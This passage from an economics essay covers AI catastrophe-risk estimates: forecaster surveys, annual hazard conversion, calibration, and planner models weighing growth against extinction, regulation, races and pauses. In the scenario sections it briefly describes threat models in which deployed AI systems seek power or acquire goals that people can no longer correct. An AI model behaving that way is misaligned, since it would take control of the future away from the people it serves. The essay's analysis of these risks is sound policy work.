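People often use "probability of doom" for estimates of different events. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the AI Impacts median as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, and point out that people might lose control of their future while remaining alive and prosperous.

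The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Their threshold was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the Institute's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity.

The choice of event can also change how far apart two groups seem to be. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports each group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, a difference of a factor of about 170. When the question was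 whether more than 60 per cent of people would die within a five-year period, the medians were 32 and 1 per cent, a factor of 32.

The estimates also depend on what forecasters are asked to assume. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey in 2022 put the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' figure rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so the two groups still disagreed by a factor of six.

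### From a total to an annual hazard

The planning equation needs an annual hazard, but most of these estimates cover decades. If P is the probability over n years and the danger is spread evenly, the annual hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10 per cent risk over 30 years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35 per cent. The same 10 per cent would be 1.05 per cent a year over a decade and 0.11 per cent a year over a century. The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so its median can't be converted to an annual risk without assuming one.

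| Estimate | Total probability | Even annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress: over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress: same | 10% | 0.14% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026: extinction within a decade | over 10% | over 1% |

The last row is the personal view of Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports this estimate. It is less than four times the total probability of extinction given by the 2022 experts, but its annual hazard is about 27 times theirs.

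Few people expect the danger to be spread evenly. If the whole 10 per cent fell in the three years when the first very powerful systems appeared, the hazard would be about 3.5 per cent in each of those years and zero in the other 27. The higher hazard would make the ambiguity multiplier smaller in those three years. With the exponential f, a loss of 1 and a coefficient of 10, the multiplier is about 28 at the evenly spread hazard of 0.35 per cent and about 2.9 at 3.5 per cent. The panel's medians for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year after that.

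### Why nobody is calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but nobody who has estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe has had an outcome to compare it with. These estimates are uncalibrated in the sense that nobody has been able to check their accuracy, which doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

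Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about which risk estimate is right. Suppose one person thinks the annual hazard is 0.35 per cent and another thinks it is a tenth of that. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 96.6 per cent on the first estimate and 99.7 per cent on the second, so such a decade would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by only about 3 per cent.

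Vague estimates can't be scored. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. His estimate could still have been right even if neither happens.

The tournament's organizers wanted to reward good long-range forecasts, so they asked participants to predict what other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. However, superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. A good score may therefore reflect knowledge of the group rather than of the risk.

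Forecasts about nearer events can be checked against outcomes. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The clearest forecasting failure described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
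| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But both overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not too conservative about everything. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Success on such questions is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters.

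The superforecasters have since changed their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date.

The 2026 panel's answers only partly support the conclusion that anyone who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the risk. In a simplified calculation where progress is either slow or rapid, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 20 per cent chance would therefore put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent, and raising that chance to 50 per cent would take the risk to 6 per cent. Even certainty of rapid progress would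 raise it only to 10 per cent. A higher estimate would require a different view of how dangerous powerful AI would be, which none of the resolved questions tested. The Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

An analyst can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people could build AI systems able to plan and pursue power. Assuming the earlier steps in each case, he gave an 80 per cent chance that people would have strong incentives to build them, a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65 per cent chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that caused great damage. The product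 of these four figures is about 14 per cent, and further steps bring his estimate for the final catastrophe down to 5 per cent.

Splitting the estimate into steps shows where two people disagree, which a single figure doesn't. But raising each of the four figures by 10 percentage points would make the product 25 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points would make it 6 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki also trace pathways and insist that every link needs its own evidence, but they decline to put a probability on extinction.

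*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine based on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

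The calculation uses the standard insurance model, in which losses arrive at random at some average rate and each has a random size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that underwriters put one scenario at 1 in 500 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. The combined rate is 0.3 per cent a year, or about an 8.6 per cent chance of at least one event over 30 years. An analyst who relied only on past AI catastrophes would estimate the rate at zero, because there have been none.

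Robust control can't raise a benchmark hazard of zero, whatever the value of θ, but the robust planner can respond to a scenario once someone has imagined it and given it a small probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that spelling out scenarios can also reduce excessive fear, because implausible ones then get a low weight. It could instead increase fear, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable.

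Underwriters know roughly what a contaminated city or a long power failure would cost, but they have no claims data on how often AI would cause one, so the frequencies remain judgements. Scenarios that nobody has thought of still count as zero. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove what they call deep ambiguity, where analysts can't list everything that might go wrong.

### Is one number enough?

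Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but that 10 per cent is not unreasonable. People who defend such rough figures can point out that any decision to go ahead or hold back implies some probability, which, under the Bayesian argument for averaging, should be stated and used consistently. There is also some evidence for averaging, since the median forecast on the tournament's resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

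Sometimes the exact estimate of AI risk hardly matters. In 2022, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about that risk, but both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce threats to humanity.

Carpenter and colleagues object that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events. On that view, anyone who gives a single figure implies knowledge they don't have, and a planner should consider the whole range of estimates.

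How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by a fifth and cost 1 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth funding if the risk is above 5 per cent. In the Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent justifies the programme, but the sceptics' 0.12 per cent does not. A planner who weights the groups equally gets an average of about 10 per cent and would fund it. The average would be almost the same if the sceptics had said zero. The choice depends on whether the worried group deserves more than about a quarter of the weight, and the forecasters' record so far isn't enough to decide that.

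## What do these models imply for AI policy?

Economists who write about AI catastrophe mostly avoid estimating how likely it is. They ask how much risk would be worth taking for the growth AI might bring, or how a government should regulate developers who know more than it does.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that society uses it, and that has a chance δ of ending humanity in each of those years. Society decides in advance how long to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger then arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Extinction has a value of zero. Society should keep going until

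v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today v(c) is about 6, since economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If δ is 1 per cent, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon society stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, society stops after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction along the way. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, welfare has an upper limit, and society stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent, society should never start in either case, because g/δ is 5 and a year of life is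 already worth 6.

Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", but the planner in each calculation treats the chosen value as certain. Disagreement about δ can change the answer drastically. Suppose two equally credible experts put the annual risk at 0 and 2 per cent. With logarithmic utility, an ambiguity-neutral planner runs the AI for ever, whereas a planner certain of the 1 per cent average would stop after 40 years. The longer the AI runs, the more of the expected gain comes from the case where it is harmless, and that gain has no limit. A maxmin planner acts on the 2 per cent estimate and never starts the AI.

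*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also uses trusted probabilities ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Growiec and Prettner break the path to catastrophe into steps. An AI that does every economically valuable task better than people must arrive and take over the main decisions. Its goals must also either conflict with human welfare from the start, or come to do so later without people being able to correct them. If each step has a probability of one half, the chance of catastrophe is 19 per cent. They think such figures are too uncertain to support a forecast, so they calculate the highest risk that a planner would tolerate.

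In the paper's main example, AI raises annual growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent, and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept at most a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which the paper treats as realistic, the maximum falls to 0.28 per cent.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with logarithmic utility would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This sounds less extreme given growth of 30 per cent a year, which makes up for a cut of that size in about seven years. The money would come from consumption in a very rich future, so the figure does not show how much to spend on safety research today. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on such research. That is plausible, but it also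 depends on how much danger the research would remove, which their model does not estimate.

### A regulator who knows less than the developers

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a transformative technology. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best if the technology has large benefits and large, partly irreversible costs. Everyone in their model learns from the same public evidence and trusts the resulting probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the best policy in the model depends on thresholds for the size of the damage, and ask how anyone would estimate the damage from AI in advance.

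In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the regulator and developer start with the same probability that a technology is safe, and both trust it. The regulator's ambiguity is instead about what, if anything, the developer will learn privately during development. The regulator therefore uses a maxmin rule, choosing the policy that does best under the worst possible pattern of learning.

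The best policy is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far development may go, with no extra tax on development below the limit. This gives a developer who discovers a danger and wants to stop no reason to continue, and the regulator would want to stop too. The limit is needed because the two may disagree about whether good news justifies continuing. Suppose that taking a technology further brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 100 if it is not. The regulator would continue only if the chance of harm was below about 9 per cent, but a developer who bore a tenth of the harm would continue at anything up to 50 per cent. Between those figures, the developer would continue when the regulator wanted to stop.

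Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit this situation can lead to arbitrarily large losses. In the worst case under a policy such as a steady tax on development, the developer receives no bad news for a long time and remains barely willing to continue. This pattern is natural for a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster looks like evidence of safety.

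A regulator who distrusts the developer's learning sets the limit where the combined benefit to both would be greatest if nobody learned anything more. That limit depends on their shared starting probability, so it will be wrong if the probability is wrong.

### Ambiguity aversion applied to AI

None of these papers uses Lemoine and Traeger's ambiguity-averse planner. The following derivation, which does not come from any of them, applies the planner's condition for climate tipping points to a choice about AI capabilities.

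Let V0 be the value of the future if humanity survives and V1 its value after extinction. V1 is fixed, so nothing people do beforehand can improve it. The chance of extinction is h, and a cautious measure, such as training a less capable system, lowers h by a small amount k. The measure may cost b units of welfare today. It may also cost survivors G units of future welfare, for instance because growth or new medicines arrive later. With f and Veff as in the climate model, the measure is worth taking if

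β · { k · [f(V0) − f(V1)] − (1 − h) · f′(V0) · G } / f′(Veff) > b

The first term in the curly brackets is the gain from the lower chance of extinction, and the second is the loss to survivors.

**All of the cost falls on survivors.** If b is zero, only the sign of the expression in curly brackets matters. Since f′(Veff) is positive, it drops out, and the condition becomes

k · [f(V0) − f(V1)] / f′(V0) > (1 − h) · G

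For an ambiguity-neutral planner, the left side is k · (V0 − V1). It is larger for an ambiguity-averse planner, because a concave f is flatter at V0 than it is on average between V1 and V0. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours caution at every level of hazard. With the exponential f, an aversion coefficient of 2 and a loss of 1, the averse planner gives up 3.2 times as much as the neutral one for a small cut in the hazard, whether the hazard is 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

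**All of the cost falls today.** If G is zero, f′(Veff) stays in the condition:

β · k · [f(V0) − f(V1)] / f′(Veff) > b

This is the marginal hazard effect with its ambiguity multiplier. With the same f and loss, the ambiguity-averse planner therefore again pays less than the ambiguity-neutral one once the hazard exceeds 34 per cent.

Delaying future benefits does no harm if humanity dies out, because nobody would be there to receive them. The averse planner therefore bears the loss from delay only in the good outcome, where welfare matters least to them. But people give up present consumption whether or not humanity survives. In the climate model, one reason to save was to have more wealth after tipping. Extinction removes that reason, but the reversal remains. A planner who already expects the future to be lost gains little from a slightly better chance of survival, and would rather consume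 now.

The table shows the most each planner would give up to lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, with V0 = 1, V1 = 0, no discounting and a coefficient of 2 for the averse planner.

| Chance of extinction | Survivors' welfare: neutral | Survivors' welfare: averse | Welfare today: neutral | Welfare today: averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 0.053 | 0.145 | 0.050 | 0.108 |
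| 50% to 45% | 0.091 | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 80% to 75% | 0.200 | 0.412 | 0.050 | 0.027 |

Jones's model is an example in which only survivors bear the cost. A planner who uses the square root as f, and applies it to all the uncertainty about extinction, makes the same choice at an estimated risk of 1 per cent a year as a neutral planner makes at 2 per cent. With logarithmic utility, this planner would never start the AI that a neutral planner would run for 40 years. With the same f, the highest risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates falls from 45 to 26 per cent under logarithmic utility, and from 0.28 to 0.14 per cent under a risk aversion of 1.5.

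The derivation assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. If people survived but lost control of their future, V1 could depend on earlier choices, and preparing for life after the catastrophe would compete with preventing it.

### One large decision or many small ones

A developer who publishes a powerful AI model cannot recall it, and so faces the whole risk at once instead of a small risk each year. If survivors bear the cost of caution, this difference in timing does not change the direction of the result.

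The degree of ambiguity aversion matters if the cost falls today. If a single decision carried an extinction risk of about 18 per cent, the average estimate in the AI Impacts survey, a planner with an aversion coefficient of 2 would pay about 1.5 times as much as a neutral planner for a small reduction in the risk. A planner with a coefficient of 10 would pay 0.56 times as much as the neutral planner. If the danger is spread over decades, the annual hazard is far below the level at which aversion would reduce what either planner would pay.

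The length of the planning period also determines which losses count as present ones. If a government plans one year at a time, nearly all the growth and medical progress lost by slowing AI falls in later years, so only survivors lose it. If it makes one plan for the next thirty years, much of that loss counts as present, and the hazard for the period is larger. Both changes make it more likely that distrust will reduce caution. The one-year version seems closer to the truth for a policy that a government can revise, since people who died in year five would not be affected by growth lost in year ten.

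### Safety research and restraint

A government could respond to distrust by paying for safety research instead of limiting what developers build. Such research can make a more capable system less dangerous, and so weaken the case for holding that system back. It can't work like the sea wall in the pollution model, because no research can make extinction less bad.

Suppose that a new system would raise the survivors' welfare from 1 to 1.08, and that extinction has a value of zero. A neutral planner would build it if the chance of extinction was below 7.4 per cent. An averse planner with a coefficient of 2 would build it only below 2.3 per cent. If research cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the neutral planner builds the system instead of waiting. The averse planner still waits, and may also pay for more research. If research cuts the risk to 2 per cent, both planners build. An averse government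 could therefore end up with more capable AI than a neutral one, if its aversion led it to spend much more on safety research and the research worked.

Research and restraint can also support each other, since holding back gives researchers more time. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must work out how to give AI the right goals before it takes over, because they will not get a second try, and that competition leaves little time to do it. But they also describe work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which growth raises the risk of extinction at first, then lowers it as richer societies spend more on safety. Slowing growth could therefore also delay the safety spending. Growiec and Prettner reply that this spending may never come if the AI's goals become fixed before anyone notices the danger.

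Doubts about whether the research will succeed reduce its value because, as with clean technology, a robust planner treats a hoped-for breakthrough as less likely than the benchmark model implies. Not building a system is a more reliable way to avoid its danger, provided nobody else builds it.

### What is extinction worth?

All of these results depend on the gap between V0 and V1. Jones gives extinction a value of zero, as do Growiec and Prettner, but they differ greatly on how much better life today is than extinction. Jones chooses the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and treat life at that minimum as no better than death. Their figures can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then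 worth about 430 years of consumption, and people already enjoy 99.5 per cent of the highest possible welfare, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI.

The next table repeats Growiec and Prettner's main calculation with Jones's value of life. The last column adds ambiguity aversion, using the square root for f.

| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Tolerable risk, Jones's value of life | The same, with ambiguity aversion |
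|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 4.0% |

With a risk aversion of 1.5, ambiguity aversion roughly halves the tolerable risk, while the change in the value of life multiplies it by more than 50. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner would accept AI only if it were almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on how they scale consumption. Their finding that society would pay a great deal for safety depends much less on that scaling. With logarithmic utility and Jones's value of life, removing a 10 per cent risk is still worth about 80 per cent of consumption a year.

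An infinite loss produces a different problem. Growiec and Prettner note that if the planner does not discount the future at all, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and any path that ends in extinction is infinitely worse. Under robust control, even a large finite loss can make the worst case dominate the planner's decision. Suppose the benchmark chance of extinction is one in a million and θ = 0.5. The worst-case probability is about seven in a million if the loss is 1, and 99.8 per cent if the loss is 10. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the planner's policy would depend almost entirely on the size of the loss they assign to extinction.

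Treating extinction as an infinite loss may not settle whether to build AI either. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might lower the risk of extinction from other causes, for instance by designing vaccines, or raise it by helping someone design a pathogen. If building AI and not building it both carry some chance of an infinite loss, comparing the two losses gives no guidance.

Unlimited gains cause the opposite difficulty. With a risk aversion of 0.7, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts any chance of extinction short of certainty, because the value of 30 per cent growth for ever is infinite. An exponential f prevents this because it has an upper limit. If its aversion coefficient times the value of life without AI is 2, the planner would refuse any extinction risk above 13.5 per cent, however large the gain. A square-root f has no upper limit, so the planner would still accept almost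 any risk.

### Rivals

In the models discussed so far, a single planner controls the hazard. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two developers who race to build artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt both. Tan finds that even a large danger does not restrain them.

A stripped-down version of the argument shows why, and what ambiguity aversion adds. Suppose that a rival will deploy its system if this developer waits, and that the chance of catastrophe, p, is the same whoever deploys. A developer who gets there first and avoids catastrophe has a future worth W, and one who comes second has a future worth S, which is smaller. The advantage of deploying over waiting is

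[ (1 − p) · f(W) + p · f(V1) ] − [ (1 − p) · f(S) + p · f(V1) ] = (1 − p) · [ f(W) − f(S) ]

The catastrophe term cancels, so the developer deploys no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. This holds for any increasing f, so distrust of the probability does not slow the race either. A planner who controlled both developers could choose not to deploy, and distrust would give that planner more reason for caution.

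Tan considers two ways to remove the incentive to deploy when the expected result is negative. One is a liability payment for unsafe deployment, equal to the harm to both sides. The other is an agreement that the winner share enough of the prize. Nobody could collect the liability payment after an extinction, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers beforehand, because they cannot reliably rule out that outcome.

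The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two sides decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the gain from moving first. Whether distrust can restrain a developer therefore depends on whether its restraint would make the rival more careful.

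### A pause without an agreed probability

A government deciding whether to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for a year has to compare the risk of pausing with the risk of continuing, and experts may dispute both. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe after a pause at 10 per cent, expecting other countries to pause too. An equally credible expert puts it at 40 per cent, expecting a less careful rival to take the lead. They may agree that the risk of continuing is 30 per cent, or one may put it at 10 per cent and the other at 50.

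The table shows the probability on which each planner would act. The two planners in the middle rows apply the exponential f only to the disagreement between the experts.

| Planner | Continue: experts agree on 30% | Continue: experts say 10% and 50% | Pause: experts say 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 30.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Aversion coefficient 2 | 30.0% | 33.9% | 27.2% |
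| Aversion coefficient 10 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 33.6% |
| Maxmin | 30.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

If experts agree about the danger of continuing, a strongly ambiguity-averse planner rejects a pause that a neutral planner would accept, because the odds under a pause are then less trusted. If experts disagree about continuing as well, every planner in the table prefers the pause, and the averse ones prefer it more strongly. A general distrust of AI forecasts is therefore not enough to justify a pause. The government also has to judge whether experts disagree more about the danger of continuing or about what rivals would do.

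People could disagree about the pause even if they agreed on every probability. Jones shows that the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so poor people would accept a larger risk than rich people for the same growth. He also finds that people could accept large risks from AI if it cured diseases and lengthened lives, because those gains do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. In that case, some people would die during a pause whom AI could have saved. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post extending Jones's model to pauses, reported optimal pause lengths from code that contained an error. The corrected code, released in August 2025, shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

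A government can also choose how a pause ends. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator who learns over time should adjust the limit on development as its own beliefs about safety change, not in response to the developer's optimism. Under that rule, the government would need its own experts to judge when to end the pause.
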